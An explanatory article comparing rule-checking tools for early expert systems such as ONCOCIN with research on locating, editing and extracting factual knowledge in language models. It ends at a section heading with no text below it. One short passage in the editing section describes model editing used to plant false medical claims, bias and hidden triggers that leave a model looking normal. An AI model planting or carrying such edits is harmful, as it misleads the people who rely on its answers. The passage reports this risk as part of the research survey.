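# Expert system knowledge base verification and the audit of knowledge inside neural networks

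## Expert systems, their checkers, and knowledge in neural networks

An expert system is a computer program that gives advice in a specialised field, such as cancer treatment, by reasoning from a knowledge base, which is a set of facts and rules that people have written down for it. Knowledge base verification means searching those facts and rules for defects, such as two rules that recommend different doses for the same patient. Researchers have built programs to do this since 1982. Large language models, the neural networks behind current chatbots, also supply facts about the world, but nobody wrote those facts down as a list. In the 2020s, researchers began to look for the parts of a network that produce a given fact and to change those parts to alter the fact. Such a change can contradict or duplicate something stored elsewhere in the network, a problem that builders of expert systems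 met earlier. Few published works connect the two lines of research, so comparisons without a named source are inferences from both.

### Facts, rules and the inference engine

ONCOCIN, an expert system from Stanford University, advised doctors treating cancer patients under experimental protocols. A protocol compares treatments and specifies the drugs, doses and tests for each visit. *An Expert System for Oncology Protocol Management* (Shortliffe, Scott and colleagues) reports that a single protocol document often ran to 40 to 60 pages, that a major centre might have 30 to 60 protocols in use, and that doctors in a busy clinic often relied on memory. The Stanford group turned the documents into rules, starting with those for Hodgkin's disease and the non-Hodgkin's lymphomas.

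A fact in ONCOCIN is the value of a parameter, a named attribute of a patient, drug or test, such as the white blood cell count. A rule is an if-then statement, and the program draws its conclusion when its conditions hold. Rule 75, for instance, applies to the drugs in two named combinations. It sets the dose at 75 percent of the previous dose if a new cycle of treatment is starting after an aborted one and the blood counts do not call for a lower dose.

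Rules form a chain when one uses another's conclusion. For the drug DTIC, Rule 33 covers white cell counts from 1,500 up to 2,000 and sets the adjustment for low white cells at 25 percent instead of the default 100 percent. Rule 78, which covers all drugs, then applies either that adjustment or the matching one for platelets, whichever is smaller, to the previous dose.

The inference engine is the program that applies the rules to a case. ONCOCIN's engine applies rules when it receives new data that they use (forward chaining), and when it needs a value, it looks for rules that conclude it (backward chaining). It tries rules that define a value first, then normal rules, and uses default rules only if the others have failed. Because ONCOCIN stores the instructions for carrying out a task separately from the medical rules, and the rules follow a fixed format, another program can read the rules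 without running the system.

### The 1982 rule checker

Motoi Suwa, Carlisle Scott and Edward Shortliffe wrote such a program while ONCOCIN's knowledge base was still growing. Preece's survey *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, from about 1994, says it is generally believed to be the first verification tool for knowledge-based systems. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe built it because, as they explain in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, even hundreds of test cases can rarely guarantee a clean knowledge base, and a new system may be unable to run any test case until most of its knowledge is in place.

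The checker first groups rules that conclude a value for the same parameter in the same context (a particular drug or treatment). For each group, it collects every parameter that appears in the rules' conditions, builds a table of all combinations of their values, and lists the rules that would succeed in each row. It then compares the entries to find the defects.

The published example concerns the dose of cytoxan within a drug combination called CVP, after someone had added one rule and deleted another. The rules' conditions use three parameters: whether the blood counts are good enough to need no dose reduction, the number of the treatment cycle, and the number of cycles since significant radiation. The only cycle number in any rule is 1, so the checker needs only two values, "1" and "other", for each numerical parameter. With two values for each of the three parameters, there are eight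 combinations.

| Combination | Blood counts normal | Treatment cycle | Cycles since radiation | Rules that succeed, with the dose each concludes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | yes | 1 | 1 | Rule 80: 250 mg/m²; default Rule 76: previous dose plus 50 mg/m² | no problem |
| C2 | no | 1 | 1 | Rules 667 and 67: both 250 mg/m², reduced for blood counts | redundant |
| C3 | yes | 1 | other | Default Rule 76 | no problem |
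| C4 | no | 1 | other | none | missing rule |
| C5 | yes | other | 1 | Rule 82: the smaller of 250 mg/m² and the previous dose; default Rule 76 | no problem |
| C6 | no | other | 1 | Rule 600: the smaller of 250 mg/m² and the previous dose; Rule 69: the same, but with a reduction for blood counts | conflict |
| C7 | yes | other | other | Default Rule 76 | no problem |
| C8 | no | other | other | none | missing rule |

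In C1, two rules succeed with different doses, but the checker reports nothing because Rule 76 is a default and never runs when Rule 80 has supplied a value. In C6, both are normal rules, and a patient with poor blood counts would get a reduced or unreduced dose depending on which rule the engine reached first. The checker cannot determine which rule is wrong, but a reader of the table might suspect Rule 600, since it gives the same dose that Rule 82 gives to patients with normal counts.

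For C4, the program drafted the missing rule in English and left the dose blank for the expert to fill in. It is less clear whether C4 and C8 were real gaps. Rule 78 sets a default for all drugs when blood counts warrant a lower dose. If it was in the knowledge base at the time, it appears that it would have supplied a value in both rows. Its context is wider than cytoxan in CVP, and it is not among the seven rules the checker examined.

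The checker assumes that every combination ought to have a rule, but some combinations make no sense. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, the book chapter version of the article by Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, gives the example of a pregnant man. Even these false alarms could be useful. Discussion of one meaningless combination for which the program had proposed a rule showed that several separate yes/no parameters were really alternative values of a single parameter. Periodic runs also found rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. The conflicts and redundancies they found generally occurred because a rule had the wrong context, which had put it in the wrong table.

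### Anomalies and errors

Ten years later Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, sorted the known defects into four kinds. A conflict, which they call "ambivalence", exists when permitted inputs lead to conclusions that cannot all be true. A rule is redundant if removing it would not change any final conclusion. A circularity is a chain of rules that makes a conclusion depend on itself. A rule is missing, which they call "deficiency", if the knowledge base draws no final conclusion from some permitted input. The 1982 program did not check for circularity, and because it compared rules only within one table, it could not detect defects that arise along a chain of rules.

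All four are anomalies, patterns that suggest an error but may be harmless or intended. Suwa and his co-authors held that conflict is always a true error, but that redundancy and subsumption (a rule that repeats another's conclusion under stricter conditions) may not be. In ONCOCIN the first successful rule settles the value, so a duplicate does no damage unless someone revises one copy and not the other. A system that adds up evidence would count the duplicated rule's evidence twice. Preece and colleagues are more cautious and treat every anomaly as a symptom whose cause a person must find. For example, a rule may look redundant only because its author left out a condition.

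*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. The researchers extracted 405 rules from the text and had a language model search related rules for conflicts. It reported 13, and people confirmed five. In one confirmed case, a user wants comments added to code that contains a syntax error. A rule against making changes the user did not ask for conflicts with a rule that code should run. The checker works on written text and does not look inside a network, but as with expert systems, a reported anomaly is not necessarily an error.

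A system can pass such checks and still be wrong. Lydiard (1992), in *Overview of current practice and research initiatives for the verification and validation*, sums up verification as "Are we building the product right?" and validation as "Are we building the right product?" A cytoxan table that gave twice the protocol's dose in all eight rows would pass verification because it would contain no conflicts or gaps. Only validation, which compares the table with the protocol or an oncologist's judgement, would reveal the mistake. Usage varied at the time, and Preece, for example, counts verification as part of validation.

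Later tools followed the chains of rules further. Lockheed's CHECK, described in *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1987), added a search for circular rules. KB-Reducer, from AT&T Bell Laboratories, traced every conclusion back to the inputs that produce it. In *Knowledge-Base Reduction*, Ginsberg (1988) admitted that this method was intractable in the worst case but found it workable on real knowledge bases. Lockheed's EVA used a theorem prover to look for conflicts and redundancy across chains, and COVER, developed mainly at Concordia University in Montreal, made it practical to search for missing rules across chains. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) still applies the same four categories, in this case to a rule base for ethical decisions.

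### How a language model holds knowledge

According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), language models "aren't programmed directly by humans". Training on large amounts of text produces their problem-solving strategies, most of which their developers do not understand.

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers that it passes through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and about eight billion weights, which are the numbers learned during training. The weights stay the same whatever the question, while the activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes a particular text, change with each question.

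Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on one token at a time. Both add their output to what was already there:

new activation = old activation + attention output + feed-forward output

After the last layer, the network converts the activation at the final token into a probability for every possible next token. Given the words "The Space Needle is located in the city of", a GPT model predicts "Seattle".

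A transformer's weights contain no explicit rule such as "if the subject is the Space Needle, then the city is Seattle". The closest thing to a stored rule may be in the feed-forward block, which some researchers interpret as a kind of lookup. In this view, one grid of weights compares the incoming activation with many patterns, and another returns an output for those that match. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey, describes both this view and a rival hypothesis that attention matters more for storage. Under either view, a transformer lacks ONCOCIN's separation between the knowledge and the engine that applies it, because the weights that store a fact also do the computing. Those weights also help produce many other answers.

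### Localisation, editing and the case for an audit

Localisation means finding the parts of a network that produce a given fact or behaviour. The best-known method comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They ran a network on a sentence about the Space Needle, for which the right answer was "Seattle", and recorded all its activations. They then ran it again with random noise added to the numbers for "Space Needle", which usually makes the network get the answer wrong. They repeated the noisy run many times, restoring one recorded activation each time, and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered. Over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last token of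 the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward blocks accounted for much more of the effect at that token than attention did.

An edit is a change to a trained network's weights meant to alter a chosen fact. Meng and colleagues changed the weights of a single feed-forward block so that the network would place the Space Needle in Paris.

Later results count against the simple conclusion that they had found where the fact was kept. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models built on the Qwen design, recall depends mostly on attention in the early layers. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for sets of layers that must process a name for the network to answer correctly, and from which no layer could be dropped. The sets averaged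 about six layers in Llama 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, often with gaps between the layers. In roughly 80 percent of cases a different set also worked, though it is unknown whether the networks normally use these alternatives. On their account, an edit can succeed because it interferes with a necessary step, wherever the fact itself may be, so editing a block is not much like editing a line in a rule list.

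People edit models because facts go out of date and full retraining is expensive. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, sort the editing methods into three families. Some locate and change the relevant weights, some train a helper network to predict the change, and some keep the new facts in an outside memory and leave the weights unchanged. Most methods need only one example per fact. Changing ten facts in a seven-billion-weight model took under seven seconds with one method, once its helper network was trained, and almost 170 seconds with another.

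Editing a model takes few resources, which also makes it useful to attackers. Researchers have used editing to insert false medical claims, social bias and hidden triggers, and *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) warns that an edited model may otherwise look normal. Youssef and colleagues add that model-sharing websites do not verify what uploaders claim to have changed.

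Developers of editing methods test their results, usually by checking that the chosen answer has changed, that reworded questions get the new answer, and that unrelated answers have stayed the same. In a standard test, the method of Meng and colleagues scored 99.8 percent on the chosen answers and 88.1 percent on the reworded questions. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris could pass all three checks and still answer "the United States" when asked which country the tower is in.

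## What the checks require, and what can be read out of a network

A checker such as COVER could report a conflict if one rule placed the Space Needle in Paris and another placed it in the United States. It would need both rules in a fixed format, and a person would have to declare that nothing can be in both places. A language model comes without formatted rules or declared constraints, so the older checks can only work on what researchers can extract from it.

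### What a checker had to be given

Preece and Shinghal, in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, define a knowledge base as a set of rules together with a set of declarations. Each rule has the form

L₁ and L₂ and … and Lₘ → M

where each L is a condition and M is the conclusion. The declarations consist of every input the system may receive, every final conclusion it may give, and the constraints, which are statements that cannot be true together. An environment is any set of declared inputs that breaks no constraint.

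The checks depend on these lists. Preece and colleagues describe a rule that concludes that a tenured teacher is a "PROFESOR". No other rule uses the misspelled word and it is not a declared final conclusion, so a checker can report that the rule leads nowhere. Without the list of final conclusions, the checker would treat the misspelled word as one of them. In a fault-diagnosis system built for NASA, one rule required both "aah off" and "gyro on". A declared constraint ruled out that combination, so COVER reported that the rule could never run. The rule's first condition should have been "aah on". Experts do not have to think of every constraint in advance, because early runs of a checker often show which ones are missing.

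Each rule must also be readable on its own and mean the same thing wherever it stands in the list. Preece and Shinghal define anomalies by what the rules state, regardless of the order in which a program runs them. Inference must be monotonic, meaning that a conclusion that follows from some inputs still follows when more are added. A checker can then record only the smallest environments that produce a conclusion, since every larger permitted environment produces it too. If a new input could cancel the conclusion, the checker would have to test the larger environments as well, and 20 inputs that may each be present or absent already make more than a million combinations.

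The check does not cover the inference engine. Preece and Shinghal regard this as a strength, because people can verify the engine and the knowledge base separately. Someone still has to specify how the engine draws inferences, how it handles uncertainty and how it chooses among rules when several apply. Preece and Shinghal's definitions leave out rules with numerical degrees of certainty.

### How expert systems broke the assumptions

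DMS1, a fault-diagnosis system at Bell Canada, had two rules about the same warning lamps. One applied when four lamps were lit and recommended replacing the A and B cards at two places in the equipment. The other required only the first three lamps to be lit and recommended replacing the B cards at just one of those places. With all four lamps lit, both rules applied. The engine took rules in the order they appeared, and the four-lamp rule came first, so the user got the advice the designer intended.

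COVER had no information about the order, so it reported the stricter rule as redundant. This was not an error, but Preece and Shinghal objected that the designer had "hidden" knowledge in the ordering. The second rule was meant for cases in which the fourth lamp was off, but it lacked that condition. They suggested adding it. The rules stayed as they were because such conditions would have made them more complicated.

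MYCIN, an earlier Stanford system that diagnosed infections, had a similar problem inside its rules. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, discusses a rule about meningitis in alcoholics that checks that the patient is over 17 before it checks for alcoholism. The order of two conditions joined by "and" makes no logical difference, but in MYCIN it determined the order of the questions, so the age condition stopped the program from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic. The knowledge base did not include the assumption behind this order, that children are not alcoholics.

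Clancey found a whole diagnostic plan in the order of the conditions within MYCIN's rules, from whether there was an infection to which bacteria the treatment should cover. The order of the rules carried no such plan, since it only reflected when people had entered them. Rebuilding the system with its strategy written out separately took many hours of consultation with the original authors.

The meanings of terms also shifted. In MYCIN, "significant" came to cover both evidence of infection and cultures free of contamination, because people writing later rules used it for whatever they needed. Clancey called this concept broadening and at first hoped that a better-designed rule language would avoid it. Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he described it as inherent in changing a knowledge base. A checker compares terms by their spelling, so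 it cannot detect that two rules use the same word for different things.

Some MYCIN rules also broke monotonicity. One, in effect, ruled out tuberculosis if there was evidence for both tuberculosis and a fungal infection, along with hard data for the fungal infection, so a new laboratory result could cancel an earlier conclusion.

In other systems, the result depended on which rule ran first. Zhang and Luqi (1999), in *Approximate declarative semantics for rule base anomalies*, describe rule languages in which the conclusion "not D" deletes D from the program's current facts. Suppose one rule says "if A then D", another says "if B then not D", and both A and B hold. If the first rule runs first, the program adds D and then deletes it. If the second runs first, there is nothing to delete, and the first rule then adds D, which remains. Zhang and Luqi concluded that it is hard to give such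 rules a purely logical reading, and offered an approximate one.

The declarations were often missing as well. *Verification and Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* (Tsai, Vishnuvajjala and Zhang, 1997) cites surveys in which 52 percent of systems had no documented requirements and 43 percent used a prototype in their place. Preece and Shinghal would have preferred to check a conceptual model, which describes the knowledge independently of any one program, but none of the five systems they studied had one.

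People made the assumptions true, or nearly true, of expert systems by adding conditions, writing constraints and asking the rule authors what a rule was for. That last step is impossible with a trained network, which has no such authors.

### Locating facts in the weights

Leaving out some constants, the feed-forward block, which some researchers interpret as a lookup, computes

output = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + … + f(x·kₙ)vₙ

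Here x is the incoming activation. Each k is a key, a list of weights that the block compares with x, and each v is a value, a list of numbers that the block adds to its output if the key matches. The function f turns the strength of the match into the amount of v added. A block typically has four times as many keys as x has numbers. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva et al., 2020) proposed that each key matches one or a few patterns in the text, and that its value represents the tokens likely to come next.

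A key and its value partly resemble the condition and conclusion of a rule. An ordinary rule either runs or does not, whereas a key matches to some degree, and the block adds the values of all the keys that match. Some values raise the probability of a word and others lower it, so one more matching key can reverse the prediction, which breaks monotonicity.

Dai and colleagues, in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), tried to find the individual neurons that express a given fact, where a neuron is one of the n terms in the sum. To score a neuron, they raised its activation in small steps from zero to its normal level w̄ and added up how strongly the probability P of the right answer responded at each step:

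score = w̄ × ∫₀¹ ∂P(γw̄)/∂w dγ

Dai and colleagues labeled neurons that scored highly across different wordings of a question about a fact the "knowledge neurons" for that fact. Suppressing them weakened the answer, and amplifying them strengthened it. The researchers did not investigate how such neurons interact, although a search for conflicts would depend on that.

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the method to grammar. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ only in a word such as "that" or "those", and searched an earlier language model, BERT, for the neurons responsible. The same neuron appeared for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and another appeared for 93 percent of nouns paired with "this" and 75 percent of nouns paired with "that". By the usual measures, grammatical number was as easy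 to localise as facts were.

The search run by Niu and colleagues favoured small answers, because they adjusted a threshold until between two and five neurons remained. These neurons also had less influence than the word "knowledge" suggests. Suppressing them changed the probabilities but overturned the model's choice between the two words in at most 5.2 percent of cases. Suppressing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely, though that word can describe singular nouns and is just more common with plural ones. Niu and colleagues concluded that such neurons store patterns of word use rather than facts or rules of grammar.

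They found something similar with the editing method of Meng and colleagues. After an edit, GPT-2 XL recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". A fact about toothache in a knowledge base covers the condition under any name, as long as the knowledge base uses one term for it throughout. The edit changed something narrower than a fact of this kind.

Causal tracing is the noise-and-restore procedure that Meng and colleagues used for the Space Needle. It works on layers rather than single neurons, and researchers often restore several neighbouring layers at once. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes a variant that separates attention from the feed-forward blocks by holding the feed-forward outputs at their noisy values, so any recovery has to come through other parts of the network.

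Meng and colleagues tried their edits at different layers and reported that, averaged over many facts, the edits worked best where tracing had shown the largest effects. They took this as evidence that the facts were stored there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether the same held for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, already completed correctly. For each fact they edited one layer at a time, trying nine of the model's 28 layers, so that the model would give a chosen false answer. They scored success as the rise in the false answer's probability, divided by the largest rise possible:

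success = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

Tracing a fact to a layer did little to predict whether editing that layer would succeed, though it should have if the fact was stored there. At layer 6, the usual place for this kind of edit, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so edits worked slightly less well where the traced effect was larger. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8 percent.

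Nearly all the edits worked, which weakens this test. The average score was above 96 percent at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got much the same result when they measured success on reworded questions, used other editing methods or changed the dataset. They also designed an editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, adding the same noise to the name, and even there tracing explained only about 3 percent more of the variation.

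Hase and colleagues think causal tracing shows where information about a fact passes while the network processes a sentence, but that where an edit would work best is a separate question. They suggest that many layers could store the same fact and that an edit to one can override the others. They tested short English prompts on two models, neither larger than GPT-J, so larger models could differ. Still, a checker needs statements, and a large tracing effect at some layer gives no reason to treat that layer's weights as a statement of the fact.

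### Superposition

Networks are hard to read partly because they can represent more things than they have neurons. Researchers call this superposition, and they call each thing represented, such as "this text is about Texas", a feature. A layer with 4,000 numbers can hold at most 4,000 features at right angles to one another, which allows each to be read without any trace of the others. It can hold many more if they overlap slightly.

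*Toy Models of Superposition*, published by Anthropic researchers in 2022, demonstrates this with very small networks. Some had to store five features in two numbers. When each feature was rarely active, the networks arranged all five like the points of a pentagon, 72 degrees apart. If feature A is absent and its neighbour B is active with strength 1, a reading of A should be 0 but is about 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees. The network can ignore readings that low. If both of A's neighbours are active, the reading rises to about 0.62, and the network may respond as if A were present. The arrangement works because each feature is active so rarely that two are seldom active at once.

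Each feature is therefore spread over many neurons, each of which takes part in many features, so a checker that compared neurons one by one would be comparing the wrong units. It would also have trouble distinguishing a real conflict between two stored facts from the slight interference that superposition produces everywhere.

Sparse autoencoders are commonly used to try to separate the features again. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite each activation as the sum of a few items from a long list, in the hope that each item stands for one thing. It is unclear how much this helps, since according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the feed-forward block's own keys and values are nearly as easy to interpret.

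### Extracting rules and circuits

The oldest method of extracting rules from a network began by building the network from rules. Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik did this in the early 1990s with KBANN, short for knowledge-based artificial neural networks. KBANN turned each rule into a unit of a small network. Each condition got a connection with a weight of 4, and a rule with n conditions got a threshold of 4 × (n − ½). A rule with three conditions therefore had a threshold of 10, so all three together contributed 12 and switched the unit on, while any two contributed only 8 and did not. Training on examples then adjusted the weights, which corrected mistakes in the original rules.

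Towell and Shavlik extracted the corrected rules from the network in the form "if at least M of these N conditions hold, then …". Their method grouped the connections to each unit by similar weight and replaced each weight with its group's average. It then dropped the groups that never affected the outcome, readjusted the thresholds and wrote what was left as rules. The extracted rules were about as accurate as the networks on two problems in recognising DNA sequences.

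Rules like these could go straight into a checker because they are separate, have named conditions, and use the inputs and outputs that people chose at the start. But the method depended on building the network from rules. Each unit had a name because it had begun as a rule, and Towell and Shavlik assumed that training left the name valid. The units of a language model begin as random numbers, without names.

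Anthropic's attribution graphs, published in 2025, start from an ordinary trained model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward blocks, built from millions of features, most of which are inactive at any moment. For a given prompt, they then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. In the resulting graph, the points are features and the arrows are contributions. People prune the graph, group similar features and name the groups.

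In the best-known example, the model is prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph shows features for Dallas leading to features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". This looks like a chain of two rules. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the middle step was real. The graph also contains a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model reached the answer by two routes at once.

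The researchers reported that the method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The substitute does not reproduce the original exactly, so each graph includes error terms that nobody can interpret. The method also takes attention patterns as given and does not explain them. Understanding a graph took a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

Even a perfect graph would describe only what the model did on one prompt. A graph for a question about Dallas does not show whether the model uses the same steps when the question is about Houston, or when other text comes before it. A rule about state capitals in a knowledge base, by contrast, covers every city. To find conflicts, a checker must know what follows from every permitted set of inputs, and a collection of graphs gives only examples.

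OpenAI took a different approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), training small transformers in which nearly all the weights had to be zero. This leaves few connections between the network's parts, so a circuit, the set of parts that carries out one task, becomes small enough to read. One circuit determines whether quoted text in Python code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. Two neurons detect that a quotation has opened and which kind of mark opened it, and an attention step then copies the kind of mark to the end.

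This is close to a rule, and it covers a whole class of inputs. But a sparse model needs far more computing power to train than an ordinary model of similar ability. The researchers had not found a way to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, a small fraction of the size of Llama 3.1 8B.

### Asking the model for what it knows

Researchers can also leave the weights alone and compile a list of facts by questioning the model. The largest attempts to elicit a knowledge base this way belong to a project called GPTKB. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) started with the American engineer Vannevar Bush. They asked GPT-4o-mini for facts about him as triples of subject, relation and object, such as "Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT". The model then identified which objects were themselves named things,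 and each of these became the subject of a new question. The researchers stopped ten steps from Bush, having asked about 5.8 million names and received facts on 2.9 million. The list had 101 million triples and took 27 hours and $3,500 to make.

The raw answers contained 788,000 different names for relations, including "instanceOf", "isA" and "InstanceOf", which all mean the same thing. Merging similar names reduced the total to 567,000. John F. Kennedy and John Fitzgerald Kennedy appeared as two people. Some of the subjects did not exist, such as a series of fictional officers whose names differed only in their number.

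To estimate accuracy, Hu and colleagues had another language model compare a sample of triples with web search results. It rated 31 percent as true, 61 percent as plausible, 1 percent as implausible and 7 percent as false. The "plausible" share is large mostly because evidence about obscure subjects is hard to find.

For a consistency check, the confusion over names matters more than the false facts. Suppose someone adds a rule that nobody has two birthplaces. If the list gives one birthplace for John F. Kennedy and another for John Fitzgerald Kennedy, the checker will miss the conflict. If two different people share a name and an entry, it will report a conflict that the model may not have. MYCIN had a smaller version of this problem when the meaning of "significant" drifted.

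Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built a second version, *GPTKB v1.5*, from GPT-4.1 for $14,000. It was about as large as the first. The third version addressed the names directly. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) explains that language models learn from strings of text and have no stable identifiers for the things the strings refer to. The program therefore gives each thing a number and a short description. When the model lists "Munich" among the notable works of the actor Mathieu Amalric, the program looks up the five existing entries with the most similar names and asks a model whether one of them fits. The existing entry for Munich describes the capital of Bavaria, so the program creates a new one for the 2005 film. When very many things share a name, the program compares their descriptions in another round.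 More than 300 faculties, each at a different university, shared the name "Faculty of Law".

This was slow, because each decision affects the choices available for the next. The run took 70 days and cost $6,992, mostly using GPT-5.1 to supply facts and the cheaper GPT-5-mini to sort out names. It produced 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million things. In samples of 100 cases that the researchers checked by hand, every pair of entries with the same name referred to two different things. The program was right 98 percent of the time when it matched a new mention to an existing entry with the same name, and 91 percent of the time when the names differed. The remaining 9 percent would cause false conflicts, because a wrong merger gives one entry the facts of two things.

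The facts appear much more accurate than in the first version. In *GPTKB 2.0* (2026), a companion paper by the same three authors, human judges rated 94.5 percent of 200 triples as true and 2 percent as false. The improvement is hard to attribute because the model, the questions and the method of judging had all changed. The descriptions helped, since the share of triples that an automatic judge rated true fell from 92.8 to 80 percent when it was given the triples without them.

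Hu and colleagues also recorded how each fact entered the list, including the chain of questions that led to it and the alternatives the program considered for each name. If a checker reported an anomaly, a person could trace it to the answer that caused it and see whether the fault was in the answer or in the sorting of names. The record does not connect the answer to any weights.

A list of this kind may also depend on how the model was questioned. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) notes that the original GPTKB came from one run, in English, from one starting point, with an artificial limit on depth. The starting point seems to matter little, since almost any subject leads quickly to well-connected ones such as New York or the Second World War. It is harder to rule out an effect from the other choices. A fact may be missing from the list because the model doesn't have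 it or because the questions didn't bring it out.

GPTKB also has facts but no rules. It could contain the facts that the Space Needle is in Seattle and that Seattle is in the United States, but no rule that a building is in the same country as its city. People could add that rule, along with constraints such as "a building is in only one country", and run the whole collection on an engine whose behaviour they know. The latest version has 207,633 relations, so they would have to choose which to start with. All the older checks would then apply to the list and the added rules, but not to the model. The model may combine the same facts in some other way, or fail to combine them, and its answer may change with the text before the question.

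The table sets the three kinds of material against what the checkers assumed.

| What the checkers assumed | Located components | Extracted rules and circuits | Elicited knowledge base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate statements with a fixed meaning | No: facts share neurons and layers | Yes for KBANN; partly for circuits, which people have to interpret | Mostly, once names are sorted out |
| Declared inputs and final conclusions | No | Only for small, chosen tasks | No, but people can add them |
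| Declared constraints | No, and there are no named statements to write them about | People can add them where the parts have reliable names | People can add them |
| New inputs never cancel a conclusion | No | Not in general | Yes for the list with a suitable engine; no for the model |
| An engine with known properties, separate from the knowledge | The arithmetic is known, but the same weights hold the knowledge | Yes for KBANN's extracted rules; attribution graphs only approximate the model | Yes for the list; no for the model |

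## Conflicting rules and contradictory beliefs

To define a conflict exactly, let K be a set of rules, E an environment, and K(E) everything that follows from E, including the inputs themselves. The knowledge base contains a conflict if

for some permitted E, K(E) contains a forbidden set

A forbidden set is a set of statements that together break a constraint. Every statement forms a forbidden set with its own negation, and people declare the others. Whether rules conflict depends on what follows from the inputs, so two rules with opposite conclusions do not conflict if no permitted environment satisfies the conditions of both.

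### Conflicts along a chain of rules

Lockheed's CHECK compared rules two at a time. According to Preece and colleagues, it counted two rules as conflicting only if they had the same conditions and opposite conclusions. It therefore missed the conflict between "if P and Q then R" and "if Q then not R", although both rules apply whenever P and Q hold.

Chains are harder still for this kind of comparison. Suppose a knowledge base has these rules:

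- TeachingAssistant → Teacher
- Teacher → Staff
- TeachingAssistant → not Staff

Every teaching assistant is then both staff and not staff. The two rules about staff share no condition, and only the rule that teaching assistants are teachers connects them. A checker could report every pair of rules with opposite conclusions, but most such pairs are harmless, because one rule applies when some condition holds and the other applies when it doesn't. To separate real conflicts from harmless pairs, the checker has to determine which inputs lead to each conclusion.

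KB-Reducer, a program from AT&T Bell Laboratories, looks for conflicts by building a label for every conclusion. It first sorts the rules into levels. A rule whose conditions are all inputs is at level 0, and any other rule is one level above the highest rule it depends on. Working upwards, the program combines the labels of each rule's conditions, discards any environment that contains a smaller one, and adds the result to the label of the rule's conclusion. It then compares this label with the label of every conclusion that is incompatible with that one.

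Preece and colleagues illustrate the method with five rules about a university. They declare two constraints: nobody is both a student and staff, and everyone enrolled is a university member.

| Rule | Level | Environment that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. UniversityMember and Enrolled → Student | 0 | {UniversityMember, Enrolled} |
| 4. Enrolled and not HasBScDegree → Undergraduate | 0 | {Enrolled, not HasBScDegree} |
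| 5. UniversityMember and Teacher → Staff | 0 | {UniversityMember, Teacher} |
| 2. Student and not HasBScDegree → Undergraduate | 1 | {UniversityMember, Enrolled, not HasBScDegree} |
| 3. Student and HasBScDegree → GraduateStudent | 1 | {UniversityMember, Enrolled, HasBScDegree} |

Student follows from {UniversityMember, Enrolled} and Staff from {UniversityMember, Teacher}. The combined set, {UniversityMember, Enrolled, Teacher}, breaks no constraint on the inputs, so a member who is enrolled and also teaches would be classified as both student and staff. KB-Reducer therefore reports rules 1 and 5 as conflicting. Undergraduate and GraduateStudent would cause no such conflict even if they were declared incompatible, because one requires a BSc degree and the other requires not having one.

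The remedy depends on whether the university employs teaching assistants. If it does, the constraint against student staff is wrong. If it does not, declaring that enrolled people do not teach will remove the conflict.

Labels also work when a rule depends on something being false. Preece gives the following rules, in which a, b, c and d are inputs:

- a or b → p
- c → q
- p and q → r
- not r and d → not p

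The label of r consists of the environments {a, c} and {b, c}. Negating it gives {not a, not b} and {not c} as the label of "not r". With d added, "not p" follows from either {not a, not b, d} or {not c, d}. Since p follows from a alone, the environment {a, not c, d} yields both p and "not p", a conflict that takes all four rules to find.

### What the search costs

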